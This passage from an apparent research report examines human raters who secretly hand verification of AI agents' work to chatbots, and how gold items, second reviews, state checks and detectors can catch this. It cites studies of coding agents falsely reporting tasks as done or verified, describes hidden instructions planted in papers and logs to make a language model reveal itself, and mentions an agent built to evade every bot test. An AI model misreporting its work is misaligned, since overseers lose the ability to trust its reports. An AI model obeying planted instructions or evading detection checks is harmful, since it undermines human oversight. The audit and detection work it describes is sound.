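Wrong verdicts probably do more harm among raters who delegate secretly than they did in these experiments. Jain and colleagues paid by the hour, asked participants to put quality before quantity and warned them repeatedly about the model. A rater who opens a forbidden chatbot to finish sooner has a stronger reason to accept its answer. The answer also takes longer to check, since reading an agent's log may take most of an hour, while a fact-checker can look up a sentence in a few minutes. Jain and colleagues cite earlier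 experiments in which people relied more on AI when its explanations were harder to check.

The benefit of evidence may not carry over in full either. The DeepMind researchers had a program confirm that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. A chatbot's list of calls from a pasted log has no such check, so the chatbot might invent a call or leave one out. Quotations are also better for showing that something happened than that it didn't, and the lamp refund claim is false because a call is missing from the log.

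For agent logs, a safer equivalent would be a complete list of the calls that can change the database, with their arguments and the tools' outputs. An ordinary program can extract this list, so no language model has to decide what is relevant. For the lamp item, the list would be empty, and the rater would see that nothing in the record supports the refund. If the list contained a return call, the rater would still have to check that it was for the right order and item and that the shop's policy allowed the return.

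## What delegation does to quality audits

When a rater copies a helper's wrong verdict, only an audit can catch the mistake. No published experiment appears to have tested gold items, agreement checks or second reviews on raters known to delegate, so the effects below are calculated from assumed rates. The examples assume that a diligent rater catches 60% of overclaims and that the chatbot delegating raters share catches 30%, slightly more than the best whole-record verdicts in Advani's test would catch.

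### Three raters and one chatbot

Suppose three raters judge every final report, and a single flag sends it to a careful reviewer. If the raters are diligent and err independently, all three miss an overclaim 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time, so together they catch 93.6%. If all three always paste the item into the same chatbot and get the same answer, they catch only 30%.

Many raters probably delegate only some items. If each rater delegates one item in three at random, the number who delegate varies from item to item.

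| Raters who delegate | Share of items | Chance that all three miss an overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 6.4% |
| One | 44% | 11.2% |
| Two | 22% | 28% |
| Three | 4% | 70% |

On average, 15.7% of overclaims get past all three raters, so the catch rate is about 84%. Items with two or three delegating raters make up 26% of the total but account for more than half of the misses.

The catch rate falls partly because the chatbot is worse than a diligent rater and partly because raters who share it make the same mistakes. If each delegating rater used a different chatbot, with the same 30% catch rate but independent errors, only the first effect would remain.

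| Rule and helper | No delegation | One item in three | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag counts, shared chatbot | 93.6% | 84.3% | 30.0% |
| Any flag counts, separate chatbots | 93.6% | 87.5% | 65.7% |
| Majority vote, shared chatbot | 64.8% | 49.4% | 30.0% |
| Majority vote, separate chatbots | 64.8% | 50.0% | 21.6% |

When one rater's flag is enough and raters delegate a third of the time, the chatbot's lower catch rate reduces the share of overclaims caught by about 6 percentage points, and shared errors reduce it by another 3. When raters always delegate, the reductions are 28 and 36 points. Under majority vote, almost all of the loss comes from the lower catch rate. Sharing a chatbot even helps raters who always delegate, because a majority of three weak, independent chatbots misses more overclaims than one of them alone. Persuading raters to use different chatbots would therefore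 help a developer only if a single flag is enough.

Even with a better chatbot, three raters who always delegated would catch no more overclaims than one. If the chatbot caught 60% of overclaims, as many as a diligent rater, the three would catch 60%, while three diligent raters working independently would catch 93.6%. Some current models may be about that good. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in coding agents' reports, given the record of the preceding work. It caught 59.7% of them.

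Delegation can also make the ratings look better. Suppose that 20% of claims are false, and that diligent raters and the chatbot each wrongly flag 10% of true claims. If one flag is enough to send a claim to the reviewer, three diligent raters send 27% of the true claims and three who share a chatbot send 10%, so the reviewer has less work and sees fewer false alarms. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is about 0.25 between two diligent raters, 0.26 if both delegate a third of the time, and 1 if both always delegate. As delegation increased, a developer who monitored agreement would notice nothing at first and would eventually see a perfect score.

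### Gold items that a chatbot can pass

*On the state of reporting in crowdsourcing experiments* (2021) recommends that researchers describe how they selected gold items, how often the items appeared and what score workers needed to pass. When raters delegate, selection matters most, because a test made of easy items can't distinguish a careful person from a chatbot.

Blatant planted errors, such as an agent announcing a refund right after the tool returned "refund denied", are easy to catch. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 95% for these errors, for both diligent raters and the chatbot. For subtle errors, such as the missing return call for the desk lamp, it uses the catch rates of 60% and 30%.

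| Gold test | Diligent rater passes | Delegates one item in three | Always delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant errors, 8 of 10 to pass | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Subtle errors, 8 of 10 to pass | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| Subtle errors, 5 of 10 to pass | 83% | 62% | 15% |
| Subtle errors, 9 of 20 to pass | 94% | 75% | 11% |

If an audit replaced blatant errors with subtle ones but kept the old pass mark, most diligent raters would fail. The pass mark has to reflect what a careful person can achieve on the subtle items, and a longer test better separates diligent raters from those who delegate. Even so, a rater who delegates one item in three usually passes. The test must also include true claims, to measure how often raters wrongly flag them as false.

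The percentages in the last column are averages over many sets of gold items. If every rater gets the same ten items and the chatbot answers consistently, the raters who always delegate to it will either all pass or all fail. So all of them could pass without the developer having any reason to suspect it.

One published way of choosing gold items probably favours those that a chatbot gets right. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend items that have certain answers and look like ordinary ones. In preference data, they find such answers by taking the comparisons on which a reward model is most confident. In most of the six datasets they examined, the model agreed with people on more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. Items that are easy for one language model are probably easy for others,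 so a rater who delegated would do well on a test made of them.

Their second criterion, resemblance to ordinary items, still applies. In a test with 90 annotators on Prolific, scores on these realistic items separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than scores on items that openly gave an instruction, such as "Please select the first option". The test was about carelessness and did not cover delegation.

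Liu and colleagues also analysed annotators who know that a bonus depends on passing. As the number of gold items, *n*, grows, a strategic annotator can reduce effort to just above the level needed to pass. The variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*), whereas it would shrink exponentially if the annotator's effort stayed constant. A rater who knows the pass mark could similarly delegate as many items as possible while still passing.

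### When a second review repeats the first

Suppose 70% of completion claims are true, so the odds that a claim is true are 7 to 3. A reviewer passes 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so each independent pass multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. After three independent passes, the odds are 63 to 1, and the developer can be 98.4% confident in the claim. If all three reviewers copied one answer from the same chatbot, the developer has the evidence of only one pass, so the odds are 7 to 1 and the confidence should be 87.5%. Among 100 claims that all three reviewers passed, a developer who treats the passes as independent expects about 1.6 to be false, but on average 12.5 are.

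The assumption in this example that the chatbot catches 70% of false claims is generous. If it catches only 30%, one pass raises the confidence from 70% to 75%, and three independent passes raise it to 83%.

Software that searches for wrong labels can have the same weakness. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines methods that train a model on a dataset's labels and then flag labels to which the model assigns a low probability. These methods work when errors are rare. But in a collection of 400,000 labelled documents, the errors were frequent and systematic, so the model learned them too and predicted them with high confidence. The researchers concluded that only human review could establish the error rate. If many raters copy their verdicts from one chatbot, a model trained on those verdicts may also learn the chatbot's errors.

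Statistical audits also need a trustworthy reviewer. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) presents a method for choosing which labels an expert should check to get a guaranteed error margin with as few checks as possible. The guarantee assumes the expert's answers are correct, although the paper acknowledges that experts can be wrong. If the expert delegates the checks to a language model, the method can produce a narrow margin around a wrong estimate.

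### JABER and the limits of repeated inspection

The second-review example assumes that the developer either ignores the shared helper or knows about it for certain. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) models the situation in between, in which a system allows for the possibility that its reviewers share a bias but can't observe it. The system holds one label for an item and may ask another reviewer to inspect it, obtain a fresh label, send the item to an arbitrator, accept the label or leave the item unresolved. Each further check carries a penalty, and a wrong final label carries a larger one.

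JABER keeps a probability for every combination of two unknowns, whether the label is correct and whether a bias is active. The bias persists across reviews of the item and pushes them in the same direction. Without it, a reviewer supports a correct label with probability *σ*(*w*) and a wrong one with probability *σ*(−*w*), where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) and *w* measures how reliable the review is. A bias of strength *d* in favour of the label raises the probability of supporting a wrong label to *σ*(*d* − *w*). With *w* = 1.1, for example, reviewers support correct labels 75% of the time and wrong ones 25% of the time. A bias of *d* = 2.2 makes them support wrong labels 75% of the time.

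When *d* is larger than *w*, a wrong label gets more support than opposition. Yang, Liwang and colleagues prove that a system that treats the reviews as independent then becomes more certain that the wrong label is correct as it collects more reviews.

Knowing about the bias prevents this false certainty but may not reveal the answer. If *d* is exactly twice *w*, inspections look the same whether the label is correct without bias or wrong with it. Suppose the second of these is the case. If the system starts with probability *b* that the label is correct and probability *r* that the bias is active, its confidence after endless inspections settles at

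*b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)*r*].

With *b* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.7, so the system ends where it began, however many reviews it buys.

Collecting a fresh label can help if bias, relative to the reliability of the judgment, affects fresh labels differently from inspections of existing ones. The same applies to second reviews of agents' work. If the second reviewer pastes the log into the same chatbot, asking for a new verdict instead of an opinion on the old one changes little. A person who reads the log, or a check of the system's state, is much more likely to add information.

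In the researchers' tests on FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify against Wikipedia, one claim wrongly denied that *The Hobbit* was published on 21 September 1937. Its initial label, "refuted", was correct. But the background text given to the reviewers put the date at 22 September, so both an inspection and a fresh label supported the claim. JABER switched to the wrong label, with an estimated 75.6% probability that it was correct. Because JABER also flagged that the reviewers might be relying on the same text, it sent the claim to an arbitrator that had not seen the text, and the arbitrator restored the correct label.

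JABER's measured gains are modest. In simulations, it reduced the combined cost of checks and errors by 4.65% on average, compared with a version that tracked the label and the bias separately. Planning several steps ahead instead of one reduced this cost by 10.05% when the cost assigned to errors was high and by 3.40% when it was lower. The simulated reviews followed JABER's formula with known parameters, which favours the method.

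JABER made no final errors on 40 FEVER claims, eight of which started with a wrong label, but several simpler methods also made none. It cost 2.67% less than the version with separate probabilities and the same as a plan with a fixed order of checks. With lower penalties for wrong and unresolved labels, JABER cost 19.33% more than the version with separate probabilities.

On deliberately misleading items in LLMBar, another of their datasets, further judgments supported 68.8% of correct initial choices and 68.5% of incorrect ones. Paying for more such judgments was worse than accepting the first. A developer could run the same comparison on a few hundred reports that have state checks. If second reviewers support false completion claims almost as often as true ones, the reviews add little, even if no one can prove that the reviewers delegated.

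### When delegation pays

Delegating benefits a rater who cares only about money when the time saved is worth more than the penalty times the resulting increase in the chance of being penalized. Only the increase counts because diligent raters also fail some gold items and lose money for it.

Suppose a rater earns $30 an hour and needs 30 minutes to check an item by hand but 3 with a chatbot. Delegation saves 27 minutes, worth $13.50. One item in 20 is gold, and the rater pays a fixed penalty for every gold item missed. If the gold items are obvious and the chatbot catches as many as a diligent rater would, delegating doesn't increase the rater's risk of a penalty, so raising the penalty can't deter it.

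On subtle items, delegation raises the rater's miss rate from 40% to 70%. This adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a penalty on an item, so the penalty must exceed $900 to make delegation unprofitable. But at $900, a diligent rater would lose an average of $18 per item in penalties, more than the $15 the item pays. Using more gold items would allow a smaller penalty for each miss, but the diligent rater's average loss would stay the same.

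The scheme becomes workable if diligent raters catch 90% of the gold items and the chatbot still catches 30%, because a $450 penalty is then enough and costs a diligent rater an average of $2.25 per item. Good gold items are therefore easy for a person who reads the record and hard for a chatbot.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result about raters who see an AI's answer and can submit it unchanged. Checking improves an answer only when the AI got it wrong, so if the AI errs on 1% of items, checking can improve at most one answer in a hundred. To keep raters checking, any payment that depends only on the accuracy of submitted answers must therefore grow without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The proof covers bonuses for agreeing with other raters, and bonuses for gold items if these are no harder for the AI than ordinary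 ones.

With completion claims, this can happen even if the chatbot is useless at catching false ones. If only 2% of claims are false, a chatbot that passes every claim is right 98% of the time. A rater paid for accuracy then has almost nothing to gain from reading the records. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors also miss a disproportionate share of rare errors, so making agents more honest does not make it easier to find their remaining false claims.

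Yin and colleagues propose mixing in "sentinel" items, on which the AI gives a wrong answer, and paying raters a bonus for getting them right. In their simplest example, a rater's effort equals the share of sentinel items multiplied by the value of the bonus, so the AI's accuracy on other items no longer affects effort. A developer who supplies the chatbot can plant errors in its answers. If raters use private chatbots, the developer has to select tasks that chatbots get wrong, which can make the mix of tasks less representative. Yin and colleagues think the AI's past mistakes, once people have corrected them, are especially hard to distinguish from normal items.

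Support for the scheme comes from proofs and simulations in which raters respond to incentives exactly as modeled. Real raters may respond less. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, a bonus for accuracy did not eliminate over-reliance. A delegating rater also makes choices that the developer can't see, such as which model to use and how long to let it reason. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) derives payments for such choices, but its main model assumes that checking the finished work costs nothing, whereas checking is the expensive part when the work is itself verification.

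### Gold items from real failures

False completion claims from real agent runs make better gold items than invented errors. A developer can run agents on tasks that have state checks and collect the runs in which the check failed but the final report claims completion. Somebody still has to confirm that the claim itself is false, not just that the task failed. The developer can then give several current chatbots each report and its record, with a short, plain prompt, and keep the cases they often miss. Careful reviewers should confirm that a person who reads the record can find the problem. The set also needs true completion claims worded just as confidently.

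The developer has to replace gold items regularly because chatbots improve and workers share answers. Choosing only cases that today's chatbots miss also makes the gold items unrepresentative, so a rater's score on them is useful for detecting delegation but not for estimating how many ordinary overclaims the rater catches.

Audits for false reports can reasonably start with those that claim completion. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, compared the agents' final reports with their actions, files and test feedback. This record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. In several of them, the agent said that its code worked or that it had verified the code, although the code had never run in its final form. None of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion was false.

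Yang, He and colleagues annotated 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of them. Unfaithful claims are a broader category than overclaims, because they include statements that go beyond the evidence without contradicting it.

They also sorted 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them. In 69.3% of these, the agent had overstated what it achieved, sometimes after real work and successful tests. One agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done", but had not pushed them to the place the user's request tracked. A chatbot given the passing tests and successful push might well accept this report. These cases probably over-represent errors that users can notice, so a developer who took gold items only from complaints would miss errors users tend to overlook.

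### Verdicts that cite the decisive action

A developer can also require raters to support each verdict with evidence that a program can check. To pass the lamp refund, the rater would have to select the call that registered the return. The rating tool would check that the call exists, can change the database, concerns the right order and got a successful reply. The record contains no such call, so the rater could not submit a pass. To fail the report, the rater would select the false sentence, and the tool would show any calls that could have made it true.

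Requiring raters to cite a call does not stop delegation, because they can still ask a chatbot which call to cite. It prevents some of the harm, because an invented call or one that only reads data is no longer enough for a pass. Unlike a written rationale, the citation is something the developer can verify without judging how well the rater writes.

The best evidence for this approach comes from automated judges. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) introduces SAURON, a system in which a language model investigates both the agent's record and the final state. The model must cite a source for each statement it relies on, such as a database field or a step in the record. A separate component retrieves that source and checks the statement against it, comparing exact values directly and using another model call for interpretations. SAURON accepts a verdict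 only if verified statements support it, and it marks any requirement it can't settle in time as not met.

SAURON was tested on 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean version and one with a planted failure. It caught 97% of the failures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean runs. Two other judges, when given the full record, caught 74% and 84% of the failures and wrongly flagged 7% and 13% of the clean runs. The difference was especially large when an agent's claims contradicted the final state and when its action had silently failed to change that state. On both kinds of failure, the other two judges flagged the clean versions more often than the faulty ones, while SAURON's detection rate was 90 and 100 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

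Citations account for only part of SAURON's performance. Its F1 score fell by 0.15 when the researchers removed access to the agent's record, but by only 0.03 when they removed the step that verified statements. Giving whoever checks the work access to both the record and the final state therefore seems more important than requiring citations. All the planted failures were in runs by one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and real failures may be harder to find.

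Yang, He and colleagues report a similar improvement on real coding reports. They gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common kinds of false claim and had it compare each claim with the record and quote its evidence. This raised its catch rate from 59.7% to 87.0% and lowered its false-alarm rate from 4.2% to 2.2%. Because they introduced the list and the evidence requirement together, the experiment can't show how much the requirement contributed.

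Strict rules can also reject true claims. In one case, a coding agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, but the detector flagged the claim because the agent never checked that the file was there. Rating forms need a way to record such ordinary inferences, or diligent raters will have to fail honest reports.

### Who writes the record

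A citation is only as reliable as the record it points to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) argues that anyone who makes a checkable claim must first state what it covers, which records would settle it and who writes those records. If the necessary evidence is missing, the right verdict is "undecidable". Raters whose form offers only "pass" and "fail" have to guess in such cases, and a chatbot will readily guess for them.

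Who writes the record matters most when a claim is false because something did not happen. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) relies on a result by Zhao and colleagues that a record written only by the party under audit cannot show that nothing is missing from it. A signature may prove that nobody has altered a log, but not that the log is complete. For the lamp refund, the shop's database or payment system should record the changes so a rater can compare them with the agent's log.

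*Agentic process evidence* (2026) includes a sample record for a support agent that handles refunds. The record contains digital fingerprints of the session log and the refund policy, and names two tools, "Read" and "OrderLookup". Judging by their names, neither tool issues refunds, so this record alone could not confirm that a customer had been paid.

*ClaimReceipt* (2026) combines a sufficient record for each claim with a list, fixed in advance, of the records that should exist, so that missing records become visible. The researchers reproduced a manual audit of 1,392 past records and tested the method on 30 new transactions, where it distinguished complete evidence from evidence with missing or inaccessible parts. In some cases, the only justified verdict was to abstain.

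*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing each claim, its evidence and the result of the check separately. If a later check contradicts a claim, the system adds the new result without deleting the old one. With similar records of raters' work, a developer who discovers that a rater delegated verification could find every verdict that rested on the rater's word and recheck only those. According to the paper, such a record does not guarantee that a claim is true.

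### State checks instead of raters

A developer does not need a rater's verdict on an outcome that a program can establish. If state checks catch half of the false completion claims and raters who always delegate catch 30% of the rest, the overall catch rate is 65%. Raters can then spend their time on claims that no program can decide, such as a claim that the agent explained the shop's policy fairly to the customer.

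A developer can also use state checks to audit the raters, by drawing 100 reports at random from those the raters passed and writing a check for each. If 12 of the claims are false, the estimated error rate among passed reports is 12%, with a margin of about 6 percentage points. This estimate does not depend on whether the raters or the second reviewers delegated. The sample must be random, because reports that are easy to check may also contain errors that are easier to catch.

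The program must test the statement in the report, not just something related to it. In *AgentSWE*, an entry marked "completed" in an agent's action log did not prove that the files had reached the intended state. Yang, He and colleagues describe an agent that reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old version. A health check alone would have confirmed the false report, but comparing the version numbers as well would have caught it.

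## Detecting delegation from work logs and written text

An audit tests whether a rater's verdicts are right. A developer may also want to know whether the rater or a chatbot reached them, because a rater who delegates can still pass easy gold items. The rating tool can record what the rater does on the page, and the developer can examine any text the rater submits. Most evidence on how well these methods work comes from online surveys and the peer review of scientific papers.

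### Pasting and typing

A rating page can record when a rater pastes text or switches to another browser tab, how many keys they press and how evenly they type. A rater who submits a 90-word rationale after pressing twelve keys did not type it there. The text may have come from a chatbot, the rater's own notes or a translation program.

The 2023 studies of crowdworkers used such data mainly to check a text classifier. Prolific now uses it in a detection tool, introduced in May 2025, that looks at more than 15 behaviours of this kind, according to the company's *Authenticity checks* (2026). In the company's own tests, 98.7% of the tool's flags were correct, and the tool flagged 0.6% of honest participants.

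Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?* advises against using this check when answers are very short or when participants have to consult outside sources. Both conditions can apply to rating agents. A rater who looks up the desk lamp order in the shop's database has to leave the page and may paste the order number into a search box, and the final answer may be a single click. Prolific nevertheless turns the check on by default in its AI Task Builder, so developers who set up rating tasks there have to decide whether the flags are meaningful.

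In verification tasks, copying text out of the page is a better sign of delegation than pasting text in, because a rater who gives a chatbot the whole log will often copy it first. But an honest rater may copy a log into a text editor to search it, and a rater who copies nothing may still have used a chatbot.

### Time against reading speed

The page can also record how long a rater spends on an item, and the developer can compare this with the shortest time a person would need to read the material. *Does cleanliness influence moral judgments?*, a psychology experiment, excluded anyone who got through two or more short texts at over 675 words a minute, when most adults read 200 to 340. This removed 54 people, a fifth of the sample. People who exceeded the limit more often also scored higher on a separate measure of careless answering (a correlation of 0.55).

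At 675 words a minute, a 9,000-word agent log takes more than 13 minutes to read, so a rater who gives a verdict after three minutes can't have read all of it. That rater may have asked a chatbot, guessed, or sensibly searched the log for the calls that change the database. A better limit is the shortest time in which raters known to be careful reach the right verdict. For the lamp refund, with its three calls, even that limit would be too short to distinguish raters who delegate from those who don't.

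A long time on the page doesn't show that a rater worked independently. In the experiments on suggested labels and on fact-checking, people who saw a model's output took longer than those who worked alone.

### Which parts of the record the rater opened

A rating tool can keep each tool output, file and database page closed until the rater clicks on it, and log every click. If a rater passes the lamp refund without opening the order or the list of calls, the verdict has no basis in the evidence, whether the rater asked a chatbot, guessed or trusted the agent's closing message. The developer can therefore send the item to someone else without proving that the rater used a chatbot.

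A developer could also calculate what share of the record each rater opened, much as Smyth and colleagues counted the files each agent touched.

For verification work, the log of what each rater opened is more useful than any analysis of writing style. A text classifier may flag a rater who did the checking and used a chatbot only to polish the rationale, and it has no text to examine when a rater copies a chatbot's verdict and clicks "pass". In both cases, the log correctly suggests whether the rater did the checking.

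Checking whether a rater opened the relevant evidence has limits. A rater can open a file without reading it, or open everything just to copy it into a language model. An honest rater who finds a false claim early may fail the report and stop reading, so unopened evidence is mainly a warning sign for reports that the rater passed. The developer also has to know which part of the record decides the item. This is already established for gold items, but a reviewer would have to work it out for a sample of ordinary ones. No published study appears to have tested this signal on raters known to delegate, so the case for it rests on the reasoning that raters can't verify a claim themselves without opening the evidence.

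### Classifiers and written rationales

If raters have to write rationales, a developer can check the rationales with a detector of machine-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages from four language models. On passages of under 50 words, the length of many rationales, Pangram's detector wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of human texts in any category, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. The open-source detector flagged 29% to 49%. GPTZero also missed substantially more machine-written text at this length than Pangram did.

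Each of these passages had a single author, either a person or a model, but a rater may write a rationale and then have a chatbot improve it. Some detectors label such text "mixed". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero and Pangram rarely labeled human essays "AI", but that Pangram's false-positive rate was much higher when "mixed" also counted as AI use. Developers who act only on the "AI" label will make fewer false accusations but will miss most partial use.

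### Hidden instructions in peer review

Peer review is the closest documented case to raters delegating verification. A reviewer receives a long technical document, judges whether its claims are supported, and submits a score with written reasons. Machine learning conferences have published unusually detailed accounts of reviewers who had a chatbot do this work.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for its 2026 reviews. One banned language models, and the other allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. No reviewer who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They compiled 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They then hid an instruction in the paper's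 PDF, invisible to human readers, for any language model to include both phrases in the review. If a reviewer gave the PDF to a chatbot and submitted its answer, the review would usually contain the phrases. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

About 14 billion pairs are possible. Even if a reviewer happened to use 20 of the phrases, which make 190 pairs, the chance that one of them was the paper's pair would be about one in 76 million. The chance of a coincidental match is low because the pair is drawn at random, so it doesn't depend on the reviewer's style or native language, as a text classifier's error rate may.

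The organisers found 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked every flagged review, partly to make sure that the reviewer wasn't just pointing out the hidden text. The conference removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. As far as the method could tell, only 51 of the 506 had used a model for more than half of their reviews, which is consistent with people delegating some items and doing others themselves.

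The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but the total includes reviews under the permissive policy, so the rate among reviewers under the ban was higher. Agarwal and colleagues also say that the method catches only careless use and was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The true share of reviews that broke the rule could be several times as high.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) gives a far higher estimate for another conference, the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Pangram's own detector classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully machine-written, and more than half as involving AI in some way. It classified no reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully machine-written, so ordinary false positives are unlikely to explain the result. However, people may have begun to write more like chatbots since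 then, and Pangram has a commercial interest in the finding.

The two figures measure different things. ICLR allowed reviewers some use of language models if they disclosed it, while the ICML count includes only reviewers who had promised not to use them and whose reviews contained the hidden phrases.

Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. He argues that reviewers must have delegated the judgment as well as the writing, because the scores should have been the same if chatbots had only worded the reviewers' own opinions. But the scores might also be higher because reviewers who make little effort are both more lenient and more likely to use a chatbot. Either explanation would worry a developer who relies on raters to reject false claims.

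### Using hidden instructions in a rating task

A developer could hide a similar instruction in an agent's log, directing any language model that reads it to use certain phrases, and then look for those phrases in raters' rationales. If raters only click a verdict, the instruction would have to specify a verdict. That is acceptable only on gold items, whose correct verdicts are already known, because on any other item it would corrupt the data. A match would prove only that a language model had read the log and supplied some of the text, not whether the rater or the model decided the verdict.

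Honest reviewers sometimes find the hidden instructions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) also hid instructions in its 2026 papers. One reviewer, Sören Auer, converts PDFs to Word documents and saw the text in a paper. He assumed that the paper's authors were trying to manipulate the review and rejected it, but withdrew the rejection after finding the same kind of text in a second paper. A rater who finds a strange instruction in an agent's log could likewise blame the agent.

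The Transmitter quotes phrases from NeurIPS, such as "The claims of the paper", that a reviewer might well write without a language model. Finding one in a review is therefore much weaker evidence of delegation than finding a random pair, unless the organisers also drew the phrases at random or looked for several at once.

Prolific warns in *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* that white text on a white background can become visible in dark mode and that assistive technology may read it out. It also says that hidden text does not reliably distinguish people from AI, but it cites a study from 2020, before ChatGPT. More recent tests, described below, found hidden instructions effective against AI agents. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that these instructions may become less effective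 because models are getting better at recognising attempts to mislead them.

### Agents that complete the whole task

A rater can also let an AI agent operate the rating page. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, used OpenAI's o4-mini to build an agent that completed entire surveys. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, which are simple questions that catch people who aren't reading. Passing these checks, or gold items with obvious answers, is therefore no longer evidence that a person is present.

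Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that verifies identities and tracks behaviour over time. They also distinguish agents from people who use a chatbot to help with their answers. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply, but the distinction is sound. A rater who delegates verification usually has a real account and identity, so these safeguards do little against delegation.

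Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best independent test of detection methods. They tried twelve methods on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, under supervision. Some tests had failure rates above 16% among these people, so a high failure rate online would have been weak evidence of AI use. Others caught almost no agents. The researchers kept five tests that few people and many agents failed: an analysis of typing and pasting, a question that agents answer better than people can, two hidden instructions, and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot detector. They then ran the survey on seven platforms.

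| Source of answers | Failed the typing test | Failed any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People, in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| Commercial AI agents, simple prompt | 100% | 100% |

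People who paste text or look up answers can also fail the tests, so the platform figures don't measure the rate of agent use. They don't measure the rate of chatbot use either. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues say their tests may miss people who only supplement their own answers with a language model. The tests caught all the surveys OpenAI's Atlas agent completed alone but 66.7% of those it completed with a person's help, although a flaw in the survey's design may have contributed to the lower rate.

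One agent, whose designer knew all the tests, evaded every test it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Checking an agent's log can pay many times as much per item, so cost may be less of a deterrent to delegating that work.

Survey companies claim even better results for their own tools. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's bot check caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. A true false-positive rate of about 2.4% could still produce zero errors among 124 people. CloudResearch, a rival, claims 100% accuracy and no false positives for software that analyses how people move the cursor. Nobody appears to have tested either tool independently. Westwood told Retraction Watch that nobody can verify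 Prolific's claims until outside researchers can access its tool.

### What a flag is worth

The share of flagged raters who are innocent depends on how many raters delegate. Suppose a signal flags 70% of those who delegate and 5% of those who don't. If 300 of 1,000 raters delegate, it flags 210 of them and 35 of the 700 who don't, so 35 of the 245 flagged raters (14%) are innocent. If only 50 delegate, it flags 35 of them and about 48 of the 950 who don't, so 58% of the flagged raters are innocent.

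The table shows how the innocent share changes with a lower false-positive rate, or if the developer requires two signals whose errors are independent.

| Raters who delegate | One signal, 5% false positives | One signal, 0.6% false positives | Two signals, 5% false positives each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 2% | 1% |
| 5% | 58% | 14% | 9% |

Prolific's 98.7% precision also depends on how many participants use a chatbot. If its check wrongly flags 0.6% of honest participants and only 5% of participants use a chatbot, at least 10% of those it flags will be innocent, even if it catches every chatbot user.

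Requiring two signals protects honest raters but lowers the catch rate from 70% to 49%, and the loss can be larger in practice. In an earlier version of Rilla and colleagues' paper, *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 16 participants gave a keyword that only a hidden instruction had asked for, but only two of them had a suspicious reCAPTCHA score. Some participants who had passed every check gave identical nonsensical answers. The protection can also be smaller than in the table, because an honest rater who writes in another language and pastes in a translation may trigger both a paste detector and a text classifier.

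If a check wrongly flags 0.6% of items at random, a diligent rater who judges 400 items has a 91% chance of being flagged at least once. A developer should therefore compare a rater's overall flag rate with that of raters known to be diligent, rather than act on a single flag.

### False accusations, bias and privacy

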